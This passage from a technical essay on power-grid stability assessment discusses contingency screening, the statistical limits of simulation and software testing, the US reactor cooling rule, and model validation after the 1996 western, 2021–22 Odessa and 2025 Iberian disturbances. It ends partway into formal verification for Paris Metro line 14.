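Parallel computing helped close the gap. Each contingency can be simulated independently, so they can run on separate processors. At 13 seconds each, 100 contingencies take about 22 minutes on one processor but little more than a minute on 20. *Hybrid Simulation Measurement Based Framework for Online Dynamic Security Assessment* (2015) describes how EPRI itself upgraded ETMSP, the simulator that had been the benchmark for the Northern States Power method, to run contingencies in parallel and vary the length of its time steps.

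This made screening less valuable. A filter that halves total computing time, as RTE's could, saves about as much time as doubling the number of processors. Adding processors requires no new theory and carries no risk of wrongly discarding an unstable case. A filter that removes 90 percent of the work is harder to match by adding processors, but its advantage also shrinks as processors get cheaper.

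Simulation has advanced considerably since 2005, although operators rarely publish timings that allow a direct comparison. PJM, whose staff took part in the Tokyo Electric test, now runs a real-time stability tool with dynamic models of more than 3,000 generators. According to an extract from its operating manual in PS-Wiki's *Transient Stability Assessment* (2025), PJM simulates a selected set of faults, checks whether swings die out properly between 10 and 15 seconds into the run, and recommends changes to the output of particular generators. If the tool is unavailable, operators return to the more cautious limits in the manual.

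Operators such as PJM and MISO have therefore been willing to replace familiar limits when a new tool offered enough benefit. Japanese utilities changed even sooner. Chubu Electric's online stability control system began operating in 1995, according to the National Museum of Nature and Science's *To prevent wide Area Blackout* (2021). *Transient Stability Control System for Power Grid*, from Hitachi, one of the system's two manufacturers, describes a system of this kind that repeats its stability calculations every 30 seconds and decides in advance which generators to disconnect if a dangerous fault occurs. When a fault does occur, the system can issue the command within 150 milliseconds.

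Direct methods lost their main advantage after about 2000 because computing power became plentiful. The modelling burden and the restriction to the first swing better explain why they failed to take over earlier, when simulation was too slow for control rooms, since engineers' evaluations from the time mention both. Inertia may have slowed the move to online assessment of any kind. Amprion, one of Germany's four transmission operators, was still describing its introduction of such a system in 2025, in *Implementation of a Dynamic Security Assessment* (Franz, Fuchs and colleagues). But inertia cannot explain why operators chose simulation over direct methods once they did adopt online assessment.

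### Which operators use hybrids now

Operators settled on a hybrid, using a fast method to screen cases and simulation to make the final assessment. The extended equal-area criterion suits screening because it was developed when computing power was scarce. *Extended Equal Area Criterion Revisited* (2021), by researchers at the University of Liège and RTE, explains that the method's inventors offered it in the 1980s and 1990s as a substitute for simulation. Simulation has since become much faster, but uncertainty about how the grid will be operating has added more cases to study. The researchers therefore recommend the method again, this time for screening.

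The clearest public example in 2026 is RTE's trial of the method, which Clement, Guironnet and Stevenin (2026) describe in *Lessons learnt on the EEAC method for fast contingency screening*. The paper does not establish that RTE's control room relies on the method.

Other operators may use similar filters without publicizing them. MISO uses Powertech Labs' Transient Security Assessment Tool, which supports "batch and screened runs". In 2005 this program was part of a product that combined simulation with the extended equal-area criterion. An operator that owns the software can still simulate every case, so Powertech's customer list does not show which operators screen cases. The extract from PJM's manual describes simulation and a preselected list of faults, but no energy test.

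Recent work suggests that direct methods now have to compete with other ways of screening contingencies. *Special Report for SC C2 Power System Operation and Control* (Oliveira, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) summarizes 84 papers for a meeting of CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers. Of the papers on grid dynamics, it describes only RTE's as using a direct method to screen contingencies. Italy's grid operator instead uses machine-learning models, trained on simulations run in advance, to quickly classify the grid's current condition by its risk of instability. A tool for Slovenia uses live control-room data to report critical clearing times and measures of frequency and damping. In Vietnam, *Online Dynamic Security Assessment* (Tran, Nguyen and Vu, 2026) proposes fast simulation of a continually updated model of the grid.

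So splitting the work between screening and simulation is well established, but using certificates for the screening is less so. A machine-learning filter has no proof behind it, and neither does the extended equal-area criterion when applied to a realistic grid. Oliveira and colleagues therefore ask how such methods can speed up assessment while preserving "traceability, validation and operator trust".

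Energy tests would also be an incomplete filter for PJM because they do not cover damping or voltage recovery. PJM requires a damping ratio of at least 3 percent, which means each swing must be about 17 percent smaller than the one before, and requires voltages to recover to 70 percent of normal within 2.5 seconds. It would need additional filters for these requirements or have to simulate the cases anyway.

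Screening may become more valuable as inverters spread, because the simulations that represent inverters well are slow. These electromagnetic transient simulations follow the rapid changes in voltage and current that ordinary stability programs average out. A presentation to the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG) describes an assessment tool that uses them and starts a new cycle only every 30 to 60 minutes. Good screening could make that interval much shorter. But the extended equal-area criterion represents the whole grid as one rotating generator, and operators need the slower simulations because inverters do not behave like rotating generators.

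## Coverage: how much a finite set of simulations shows

Operators end up with a finite list of results whether they screen their cases first or simulate every one. Coverage is the share of possible conditions to which those results apply. Strictly, a simulation result applies only to the fault, clearing time and operating condition that the engineer entered. If a planner simulates 400 faults and the grid survives them all, the planner can conclude nothing about a 401st without an assumption connecting it to the others.

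### How fast combinations grow

A grid with 1,000 elements, such as lines, transformers and generators, can lose one element in 1,000 ways, two in 499,500 ways and three in about 166 million ways. At 13 seconds per simulation, the speed one supplier reported in 2005, a single processor would need less than four hours to simulate all the single losses, 75 days for the pairs and 68 years for the triples.

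Those figures are for one operating condition. If a planner divides the grid into ten areas and considers low, medium and high demand in each, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 patterns of demand. Simulating the single losses alone under all of them takes 59 million runs. Clearing times and the position of a fault along a line vary continuously, so no list can contain every value.

A certificate handles variation in clearing times and fault positions better than simulation does. But each pair of lost lines leaves a different network, so an engineer would need either a separate certificate for each pair or one that holds for all the resulting networks. The growth in combinations is therefore a problem for both certificates and simulation.

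### Why engineers accept the gap

Planners use their knowledge of the grid to infer from the faults they simulate how it would respond to others. Some of these inferences are firm. In the single-generator example, the rotor gains energy for as long as the fault lasts, so if the generator survives a simulated fault of 0.27 seconds, it would also survive any shorter fault from the same starting condition. Other inferences depend on experience, as when a planner simulates the faults closest to large generators because those are usually the worst.

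Engineers leave out most combinations of failures because each one is very unlikely. Suppose each of the 1,000 elements fails once in ten years, independently of the others, and operators need 20 minutes to secure the grid after a failure. A given pair will fail within 20 minutes of each other about once in 1.3 million years, too rarely to justify building a new line. But there are 499,500 pairs, so a failure of this kind will happen somewhere on the grid about every two or three years.

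Most such pairs are harmless because the two elements are far apart. The gap is therefore tolerable if failures are independent, but a storm or the collapse of a shared tower can cause several failures at once. NERC's table of required events includes some of these shared causes.

None of this gives a figure for coverage. NERC requires planners to explain why they chose the faults they simulate, but not to estimate how likely the grid is to fail in a case they left out.

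### The US rule on reactor accidents

Nuclear regulation is a useful comparison because the US regulator openly weighed a prescribed, pessimistic calculation against realistic simulation. The regulator's rule covers loss-of-coolant accidents, in which a pipe breaks and a reactor loses water faster than its normal supply can replace it. The fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so an emergency system must cool the core. A plant's owner has to calculate what would happen in such an accident, because nobody can test it by breaking the pipes of a working plant.

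The rule, 10 CFR 50.46, dates from 1974. The US government's online edition of federal regulations, eCFR, gives the current text under *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*. The calculated temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel must not exceed 2,200°F, or about 1,200°C. Other limits cover oxidation of the tubes, hydrogen production, the shape of the core and long-term cooling. The owner must calculate the effects of enough pipe breaks, of different sizes and in different places, to provide assurance that the most severe are included. The largest is a complete break of the biggest pipe.

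Originally, owners had to follow Appendix K, which prescribes features of the calculation, many of them deliberately pessimistic. For example, the analyst must assume that radioactive decay produces 20 percent more heat than a 1971 draft standard predicted.

In September 1988, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began to allow a "best-estimate" alternative, a simulation meant to predict what would really happen. According to its Federal Register notice (1988), research had shown that temperatures in a real accident would be much lower than Appendix K calculations suggested, and the excess caution restricted some reactors and made electricity more expensive. *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989), the NRC's guide to the new method, describes how this caution also diverted engineers from real safety questions to analyses "with assumptions known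 to be nonphysical".

One option before the change was to allow realistic models but have NRC staff lower the temperature limit to compensate for the models' uncertainty. The agency instead kept the limit and required owners to estimate the uncertainty. An owner must compare the model with experiments, work out how far its results could be wrong, and show a high probability that the reactor would stay within the limits.

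The 1989 guide accepts a probability of 95 percent, mainly because engineers already used that level in similar work. If the possible temperatures follow a normal distribution, the owner can add two standard deviations to the best estimate. A best estimate of 1,800°F passes if the standard deviation is 150°F, because the total is 2,100°F, but fails if the standard deviation is 220°F, because the total is then 2,240°F.

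The NRC kept Appendix K as a permanent option. Of the 21 commenters who addressed the question, 17 supported this, and several argued that forcing owners to change would burden those who had nothing to gain from a realistic analysis. The agency described the uncertainty method as "new and untried", apart from one use by General Electric. It considered both options safe enough, partly because a large break is so unlikely that the choice between them has little effect on the risk to the public.

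The NRC gave up built-in caution because of its cost, and demanded a stated uncertainty in return. Both approaches rely on simulation, since an Appendix K calculation is itself a simulation with pessimistic assumptions. The NRC also planned to check owners' methods against its own independent analyses. In the Federal Register notice, it called this the most effective way to review a new method, based on twenty years of experience.

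The guide relies on continuity to cover the break sizes that aren't simulated. The analyst must simulate enough sizes to infer with confidence what happens between them. Only the worst break needs the full uncertainty analysis, provided the owner can show that the uncertainty for that break bounds the uncertainty for the others. This is reasonable if a slightly larger break has only slightly different effects, and under the guide analysts should justify that assumption.

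### Where the reactor rule stands in 2026

Both options were still in force in July 2026, and the NRC had not amended the rule since 2007. That month it proposed another voluntary option in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. The option would set a "transition break size" and not require full protection against larger breaks, which owners could analyse with best-estimate methods. The NRC had proposed a similar alternative in 2009. Comments on the new proposal closed on 31 August 2026, according to *NRC to Bureaucrats* (2026), a page from PRIA, a service that tracks US regulations.

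Draft guidance issued with the proposal would also use expected frequency to decide which other events need analysis. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) summarizes the thresholds:

| Expected frequency, per reactor per year | Analysis |
|---|---|
| At least 1 in 10,000 | Traditional conservative methods |
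| Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | Realistic methods, with an evaluation of key uncertainties |
| Below 1 in a million | Generally none |

The committee, which advises the NRC, considered the approach viable but warned that removing prescriptive requirements could create new safety vulnerabilities. The thresholds make the limits of coverage more explicit than N-1 does, but analysts must still use a model or data on related events to estimate the frequency of an event that has never happened.

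### What 59 random runs show

Random sampling can also support a 95 percent statement without assuming a normal distribution. The analyst assigns a probability distribution to each uncertain input, such as the reactor's power level or a pump's performance, and draws a new value from each distribution for every run.

Let p be the share of all cases that would violate a limit. A random run complies with probability 1 − p, so n independent runs all comply with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 5 percent, the probability that 59 runs all comply is

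0.95⁵⁹ = 0.0485

which is just under 5 percent. If p is larger, the probability is smaller still. Therefore, 59 random runs with no violation give 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of cases comply. With 58 runs the probability is 0.0510, so 58 are not quite enough.

Of the two percentages, one is the share of cases that comply, and the other measures how reliable the test is. If analysts applied the test to many designs that violate the limit in more than 5 percent of cases, fewer than one in twenty of those designs would pass.

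Random sampling needs the same number of runs however many inputs are uncertain. Trying ten values of each input in every combination takes 100,000 runs for five inputs and ten billion for ten, but random sampling takes 59 in both cases. The analyst cannot replace a run that violates the limit with a new one. A test that allows one violation needs 93 runs, and the analyst must choose that test before running any simulations.

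The guarantee is also weak. If 59 randomly chosen pairs of losses were all safe on the 1,000-element grid, nearly 25,000 of the 499,500 pairs could still be dangerous. A 5 percent chance of exceeding the limit may be acceptable for a reactor because it applies only after a pipe has broken. The NRC estimates that a break above the transition size happens around once in 100,000 years, and 5 percent of that frequency is once in two million years. On a grid that has 500 faults a year, 5 percent would mean 25 failures a year.

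### Bounding rare failures

To bound a smaller failure rate, set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solve for n:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For small p this is close to 3/p.

| Highest failure rate, with 95% confidence | Clean random trials needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 |

It takes about three million independent trials without a failure to bound a failure rate at one in a million. At 13 seconds each, they would take about 15 months on one processor, or four and a half days on 100. A grid operator could run that many. With 500 faults a year, a failure rate of one in a million per fault would mean one failure in 2,000 years. It is harder to draw three million cases that represent what the grid will experience.

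### Why a fault list is not a random sample

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and come from the same distribution as the conditions the system will face in use, and that the system does not change afterwards. It also assumes that the simulator gives the correct result for each case, so it does not account for errors in the simulator's model.

A hand-picked fault list violates the first of these assumptions. The planner chose the faults because they looked severe or because NERC required them, so even if the grid survives 400 of them, we cannot estimate from the results what share of all faults it would survive. If it survived 299 randomly chosen faults, we could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of all faults would cause a failure.

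The hand-picked list may still be better than a random sample at finding dangerous cases. Suppose five of 1,000 possible cases are dangerous. A random sample of 59 has only about a 26 percent chance of including any of them, whereas a planner who knows the grid well might list all five. But if the planner has overlooked how two protection systems interact, the list might include none of the dangerous cases, and the results would look the same as if the danger did not exist.

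Planners could combine the two approaches, much as analysts following the 1989 reactor guide select the worst break deliberately and then analyse the uncertainty around it. They could keep each fault on the list but draw the operating conditions at random from historical records. This would bound the share of past conditions in which a listed fault was dangerous, but it would not cover unlisted faults or conditions that had not yet occurred. The draws would also have to be far enough apart in time, because consecutive hours have almost the same demand and the same generators running.

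### The limits of testing software

Software now controls much of a grid's response to a fault, and two papers from 1993 explain why testing can support only modest claims about software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli used the same formula to calculate how long tests would have to run. If a flight-control program must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, its mean time to failure must be about ten billion hours. Waiting for one failure would take 1.14 million years with one copy of the program, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

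Programmers can't solve this problem by fixing errors as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. The two NASA researchers fitted such a trend to one experimental program and found that it would reach the required reliability only after 23 errors were removed, and that finding the last of them alone would take about 340,000 years.

Having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote doesn't solve the problem either. If three versions each fail independently once in a million runs, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. A grid planner who multiplies the failure rates of two lines also assumes that they fail independently. That assumption is more reasonable when the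 failures are physical than when both lines depend on the same software.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. Grid simulation has some of this advantage because faults are occasional and each takes seconds to simulate, whereas a flight-control program handles ten or more inputs every second.

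Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer should conclude from a period without failures. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the program's reliability, they calculated that after t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50 percent chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 10 percent chance of lasting another 9,000. Justifying a stronger claim requires strong prior evidence from elsewhere, such as experience with similar products. But Littlewood and Strigini argued that nobody had a convincing measure of how similar two software products are.

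*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* describes a similar difficulty in the international safety standard IEC 61508. The standard highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level, but recognizes that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Littlewood and Strigini also rejected continuity as a basis for validating software. If a mechanical part survives more stress than it will meet in use, an engineer can often infer that it will survive lower stress too. Software fails because of particular combinations of events, so passing a harder test does not guarantee that it will pass an easier one. In a grid, a rotor's swing usually changes gradually as the fault gets longer, but a relay or an inverter's software can switch abruptly at a threshold. Interpolating between two safe simulations is therefore riskier when a threshold may lie between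 them.

They did not think proof removed the difficulty either, because a proof can contain mistakes and may not apply to the real product. They expected that proofs might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of no problem that qualified.

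## Validity: when the simulated grid is not the real one

Proofs and simulations both depend on validity, the agreement between the model's behaviour and the real system's. Suppose the single generator from the first section has an inertia constant of 4 seconds, but the engineer recorded it as 5. Using the recorded value, the equal-area formula and the simulation both give a critical clearing time of 0.276 seconds. The true limit is 0.247 seconds, so the generator will lose synchronism after a fault of 0.26 seconds, even though both methods predicted it would remain stable. Running more simulations won't correct the error, because every run uses the same wrong inertia constant.

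Engineers look for such errors by comparing a model's predictions with measurements, a process called model validation. Major disturbances have provided some of the best measurements, and these have revealed serious errors that engineers did not expect.

### The western blackout of 10 August 1996

On a hot Saturday afternoon, the Pacific Northwest was sending large amounts of power south to California, much of it from Canada. Two major lines were already out of service. At 15:42 a third, carrying 1,300 megawatts, sagged close to a tree and short-circuited. Five minutes later two smaller lines failed, and thirteen generators at the McNary power plant began to trip one after another because their protection malfunctioned. Power started to swing between north and south about once every four seconds. The swings grew, and 75 seconds after the first McNary trip, relays disconnected the lines between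 Oregon and California. The western grid broke into four pieces, and 7.49 million customers lost power.

Three engineers at the Bonneville Power Administration (BPA), the federal agency that runs much of the Northwest's transmission grid, then tried to reproduce the event. In *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999) set up the power flows from control-room records and simulated the same sequence of failures with the standard model western utilities shared. The simulated grid was stable. Its swings died out, its voltages did not decline, and its frequency fell only 60 percent as much as the real frequency had.

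The team changed five parts of the model.

| Part of the grid | Standard model | Revised model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-current link from Oregon to Los Angeles | Two terminals and simplified controls, which kept the link's power constant | Four terminals and detailed controls, which let its power swing |
| Automatic generation control, which adjusts power plants to restore the balance of supply and demand | Left out | Added at three hydroelectric plants |
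| Large steam turbines | Raised their output as soon as the frequency fell | Did not respond, because their boilers may need minutes |
| Voltage control at plants on the lower Columbia River | Left out several slow controls and limits | Included them, so the plants supported the voltage less |
| Consumers in the Northwest and Canada | Drew a constant current | Included motors, such as those in air conditioners and irrigation pumps |

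The differences between the curves helped the engineers find the errors. Once they stopped the simulated steam turbines from responding, the simulated drop in frequency closely matched the recorded one. Adding the voltage controls made the simulated voltages match too. After the first four changes, the simulated swings still died out too quickly, so the team turned to consumer demand, the least certain part of the model.

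The revised model reproduced the instability well. Just before the grid broke up, each recorded swing was about 62 percent larger than the one before, and each simulated swing was about 49 percent larger. In the standard model, according to a Powertech Labs analysis of the same event, each swing would have been about 40 percent smaller than the one before.

### Two models that fit the same recording

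A good match does not prove that a model is right. In a discussion printed with the paper, the Powertech engineers, Morison, Yirga and Kundur, reported that they had also reproduced the growing swings without modelling any motors, by assuming instead that more of the demand drew constant power whatever the voltage. In their view, the direct-current link and the automatic generation control had some effect but did not cause the instability.

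The disagreement mattered because the two models implied different remedies. Powertech found that adjusting the stabilizers at three power plants in Southern California would have eliminated the growing swings, and that healthier voltages would not have prevented the instability. BPA's studies indicated that additional capacitors, which support the voltage and shorten the electrical distance between north and south, would have prevented the blackout. Kosterev and colleagues objected that Powertech had chosen its demand model to fit the event, without regard to what consumers were using that day. A model fitted this way to one event may fail under other conditions.

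BPA had the better argument about method because its assumptions about demand had some physical basis, since many air conditioners and irrigation pumps run on a very hot day. But BPA had also adjusted the demand in its model after seeing the recording, and it had no direct measurement of how many motors were connected. To choose between the models, the engineers needed a second disturbance that neither team had used to build its model.

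### Warnings before 1996 and duties afterwards

In the same discussion, Hauer, a researcher at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, wrote that a working group of western utilities had already reported every modelling problem BPA found after the blackout, with the possible exception of the direct-current link. From 1988 to 1994, the group had tested the planning models against measurements. Kosterev and colleagues did not dispute this, and replied that the utilities' organization had approved the group's recommendations but had not implemented them.

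The blackout led utilities to use the revised model on an interim basis to set transfer limits. They cut one limit by 150 megawatts for the summer of 1997 because the old model of the direct-current link had weaknesses. The western utilities' council also began to require baseline tests of power plants and updates every five years, according to *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015). The test results went directly into model validation. NERC later adopted a standard, MOD-033, that requires planners across North America to compare their models with the grid's recorded behaviour at least every two years.

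Engineers have to repeat the comparison because the grid keeps changing. *Use of PMUs for System Model Validation* (Allen and Kosterev, 2013) describes how models "drift" away from the real system as new generators and new kinds of demand appear, and as many small errors add up to a large one. To check a model, engineers choose a recorded disturbance, reconstruct the power flows just before it, and simulate what followed.

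Demand remains the hardest part of the grid to model because engineers can test a generator but cannot know which air conditioners will be running during the next fault. According to slides by Kosterev for NASPI (2013), a North American group that promotes synchronized grid measurements, engineers can tune a demand model to reproduce past events accurately, but the same model can predict future behaviour only "in principle, and not in detail".

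### Solar plants near Odessa

Inverters created a new version of the problem, because a plant's response to a fault now depends on software settings that the planner may never have seen. On 9 May 2021, a short circuit near Odessa, Texas, caused solar plants across a wide area to cut their output by 1,112 megawatts, although they should have kept running through the fault (ERCOT, 2022). On 4 June 2022 it happened again in the same area, and 14 solar sites lost 1,709 megawatts. Nine of them had also lost output the year before. Inverters from a single manufacturer accounted for 65 percent of the second loss.

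Neither event caused a blackout, but both showed that planners had been simulating a grid on which these plants stayed connected. According to ESIG's *Why Aren't We Predicting Large-Scale Disturbances?*, no model of any affected plant could reproduce what the plant did in 2022, whether it was an ordinary stability model or a more detailed electromagnetic transient model. NERC said only that the detailed models were untested. ESIG did not blame the planners, who depend on data from plant owners.

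Ordinary stability models fail partly because they are too coarse. They represent the three phases of the grid as one balanced average, and they often advance in steps of half a cycle, or about eight milliseconds. An inverter's protection can respond to a spike on one phase that lasts a millisecond or two, which such a model cannot show. Electromagnetic transient simulation follows each phase separately, in steps of perhaps 50 microseconds, so a ten-second run takes 200,000 steps instead of 1,200.

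But simulating in finer steps doesn't correct a wrong setting. If a plant's protection trips at 110 percent of normal voltage and the model puts the threshold at 120 percent, a more detailed simulation will only calculate the wrong response more precisely. *Model Verification for Inverter-Based Resources for Improved Bulk Power System Reliability*, a paper in a CIGRE journal, therefore calls for accurate settings and verification of the ordinary models as well as detailed simulation.

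Planners often cannot make these corrections themselves. Manufacturers treat inverter software as a trade secret and commonly supply the detailed model as compiled code, which a planner can run but not read. When the results disagree with a recording, the planner has to ask the manufacturer or the plant's owner what is wrong. Compiled models hinder certificates even more, because the usual ways to construct an energy or Lyapunov function start from the equations.

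### From guidelines to Order 901

NERC first tried to improve the models through voluntary guidelines, but in November 2023 it acknowledged that the industry was not implementing their recommendations (ESIG, *EMT Training Combined Presentation Files*, 2025).

By then the federal regulator, FERC, had proposed directing NERC to write mandatory standards for these plants, in *Reliability Standards To Address Inverter-Based Resources* (2022). FERC issued the directive in October 2023 as Order No. 901, which covers data sharing, model validation, planning and operating studies, and how plants must perform during a disturbance.

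The order set deadlines of November 2024 for standards on performance and on recording disturbances, November 2025 for those on data sharing and model validation, and November 2026 for those on planning and operating studies. In July 2025, FERC approved the standard that requires plants to keep running through faults. FERC wanted the whole set in force by 2030, so in 2026 North America was still partway through the change. The order relies on better data, tested models and plants that behave as required, and it keeps simulation as the method of study.

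### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The most serious recent case began with two sets of oscillations. Between 12:03 and 12:08, power on the Iberian Peninsula swung at 0.63 cycles per second. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) attributes this to a malfunction in a solar plant's controls. From 12:19 to 12:22, Spain and Portugal swung against eastern Europe in a slower oscillation.

Operators followed their procedures by reducing exports to France and reconnecting lines within Spain, 11 of them according to *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026). The oscillations died out, but the voltage rose.

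Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which moves back and forth between pieces of equipment without delivering net energy. A surplus raises the voltage. A heavily loaded line absorbs reactive power and a lightly loaded one produces it, so spreading less power over more lines pushed voltages up. Spain's wind and solar plants made this worse because they operated at a fixed power factor, absorbing reactive power in proportion to their output. If such a plant absorbs 10 units while producing 100 megawatts, it absorbs only 5 while producing 50, even if the grid needs it to absorb more.

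Shortly after 12:32, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts, and the voltage rose. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the official investigation, a transformer near Granada tripped on high voltage at 12:32:57 and disconnected 355 megawatts of generation. Nineteen seconds later the grid lost 727 megawatts near Badajoz, and within another two seconds it lost 928 megawatts across several regions. Each loss removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage further and tripped more plants.

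When frequency fell, automatic schemes disconnected consumers, as designed. This reduced the load on the lines again and, according to Bialek, pushed the voltage still higher. The peninsula lost synchronism with the rest of Europe, and more than 50 million people lost power.

### What earlier studies could have missed

The loss of the transformer near Granada looks like the kind of single failure that N-1 covers. But EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) notes that day-ahead and real-time studies are effective only if their models are accurate and engineers repeat them promptly. Either condition could have been unmet on 28 April.

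Conditions may have changed faster than operators could study them. EPRI counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning that affected voltage. Control-room tools typically reassess the grid every five or ten minutes, so quick switching can outpace them. A generator had also become unavailable the night before, and nobody had replaced it. The number of scheduled units that could control voltage was the lowest of the year so far.

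The models may also have been wrong, because equipment did not behave as a planner would have expected from the rules. The investigating panel of 49 experts from European grid operators and regulators found that some plants disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed, and that several large conventional generators met their reactive power targets less than 75 percent of the time. Rooftop solar systems also tripped, and grid operators could neither see nor control most of them. A model that assumed all this equipment followed the rules would have made the grid look safer than it was.

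It is not clear how much each problem contributed, because, as EPRI points out, the public reports do not document which tools the Spanish control room had or how they performed. A wrong prediction would call for a different remedy than a simulation that nobody ran. EPRI did its review for Iberdrola and Endesa, two power companies with a stake in its conclusions. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, had blamed generators for failing to provide the voltage control that the regulations required. The expert panel found weaknesses on both sides, including the operator's reliance on switching its reactors (devices that absorb reactive power) by hand.

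The criteria for recognizing trouble were also too slow for this event. Spanish voltages exceeded 110 percent of normal for 16 seconds, according to an extract from the panel's report in the Spanish blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026). The European scale for classifying incidents counts a high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds. The earlier oscillations had not met any of the scale's criteria either.

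Simulation was useful again after the blackout. The panel's simulations indicated that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but that more inertia would not have kept the peninsula synchronized with the rest of the grid. The second result is valuable because many people had blamed the blackout on a lack of inertia, and adding inertia would have been expensive without fixing the cause.

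### What investigators asked for

ENTSO-E's presentation *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) stresses that the blackout had no single cause and that the solutions are already technically feasible. Most of them would change the grid itself. The panel wants renewable plants to respond to voltage, reactors to switch automatically, and Spain to adopt the narrower voltage range used elsewhere in Europe. It also wants grid operators to check that plants' protection settings match what the grid needs.

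To improve knowledge of the grid, the panel next called for operators to share their dynamic models and for more phasor measurement units, instruments that take precisely timed readings many times a second. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that there were too few of these instruments to reconstruct the oscillations fully. The panel also asked for a standard procedure to save a snapshot of the European grid model immediately after a major event, so that engineers can replay the event.

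The 1996 investigators had made a similar choice. BPA improved its models and added monitors that warn operators when reactive reserves run low or the angle between distant points grows too large. Utilities also began to study transfer limits season by season, which adds cases to simulate. The main recommendations from the three episodes did not include a Lyapunov or energy-function certificate. The closest to an analytical guarantee was Powertech's advice to use eigenvalue analysis, which calculates directly from the equations whether small swings will grow or die out. BPA agreed that this complements simulation. But it covers only small disturbances around one operating condition, and it would have given the wrong answer in 1996 if engineers had applied it to the standard model.

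Simulation has an advantage after a failure because it predicts quantities that instruments record, so engineers can compare the two. In 1996 the mismatch in frequency led them to the steam turbines, and the mismatch in voltage led them to the plants on the Columbia River. An energy margin is less useful for locating an error. Engineers can calculate the energy from recorded angles and speeds, and if it rises when the proof requires it to fall, some assumption must be wrong. To find out which one, they would probably simulate the event and compare the curves.

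### Learning only after harm

A method that improves through failures is hard to defend to the people who suffer them. Millions lost power in 1996 before utilities corrected errors that their own specialists had reported. The Odessa sites mostly repeated a failure from 13 months earlier. EPRI describes persistent overvoltage and frequent disconnections in Spain before the blackout. The expert panel, whose recommendations are voluntary, found that the blackout's causes closely resembled those of a 2024 incident in south-eastern Europe.

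Engineers can, however, discover that a model is wrong without a blackout. The western working group found the errors from tests and smaller disturbances. Its measurements could also have helped on 10 August 1996. In Hauer's records, the damping ratio of the north–south swing was 8.4 percent that morning, when operators briefly switched on a large braking resistor. It had fallen to 3.7 percent by mid-afternoon and was negative after the McNary trips. Hauer proposed that control rooms monitor the damping ratio live, as a precaution against errors in the calculated limits. BPA started a project to do this by sending small test signals through the direct-current link.

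So the delay came largely from institutions that had the evidence and did not act on it. This makes the delay a weaker objection to simulation than it first appears, but still a serious objection to relying on correction as a safeguard. Correction works for grids partly because small disturbances are common, most do little damage, and instruments record them. A system whose first serious failure was intolerable, or came without smaller warnings, would not offer the same opportunity for correction.

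Certificates could help prevent harm from some of these errors, because a proof can cover a range of values instead of a single one. If the engineer in the opening example knew only that the generator's inertia constant was between 4 and 6 seconds, a certificate for the whole range would limit the fault to 0.247 seconds and would hold for the real machine. Vu and Turitsyn's 2017 work on uncertain grids pursues this idea. When the worst value is as easy to identify as it is here, an engineer can also simulate that value. Both methods require knowing which quantities are uncertain and by how much, but before April 2025 Spanish operators could not see most of the rooftop inverters that then tripped.

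## Railways, aircraft and reactor shutdown: where proof was accepted

A company that writes its own control software can list every variable in it, which no grid operator can do for all the equipment on its grid, so it should be easier to prove things about software. Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with a computer's help, that a system meets a written specification. Since about 1990, railways, aircraft makers and a nuclear utility have used it on software that could kill people if it failed. Their regulators were hardly less cautious than NERC. This suggests that neither a regulator's caution nor the difficulty of auditing a proof is enough to rule proof out.

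### Driverless trains in Paris

The Paris Metro's safety equipment once relied on relays built to fail safely. Its operator, RATP, began using formal methods when computers were introduced into this equipment, according to Bonvoisin's *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* (2017). The best-known result is line 14, which opened in 1998 without drivers. Its developers used the B method, in which programmers prove a program correct while they write it.

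A simplified example with two trains shows the steps. The track is divided into numbered blocks, and the rear train is in block r and the front train in block f.

1. The developers write an abstract specification. It contains a safety property that must always hold, here r < f, and the operations that can change the situation. One operation moves the rear train forward a block, on condition that r + 1 < f.
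2. They prove that no operation can break the safety property. Each such task is a proof obligation. This one is easy, because the rear train's new position is r + 1, which the condition keeps below f.
3. They refine the specification by adding detail. The real controller does not know f, but it has a list of the blocks that sensors report as occupied. The refined operation moves the rear train if block r + 1 is empty.
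4. They prove that the refined operation never does what the original one forbade. Since r < f, the front train is in block r + 1 or further ahead. If block r + 1 is empty, the front train must be further ahead, so r + 1 < f.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until the model is detailed enough for a program to translate it into code.

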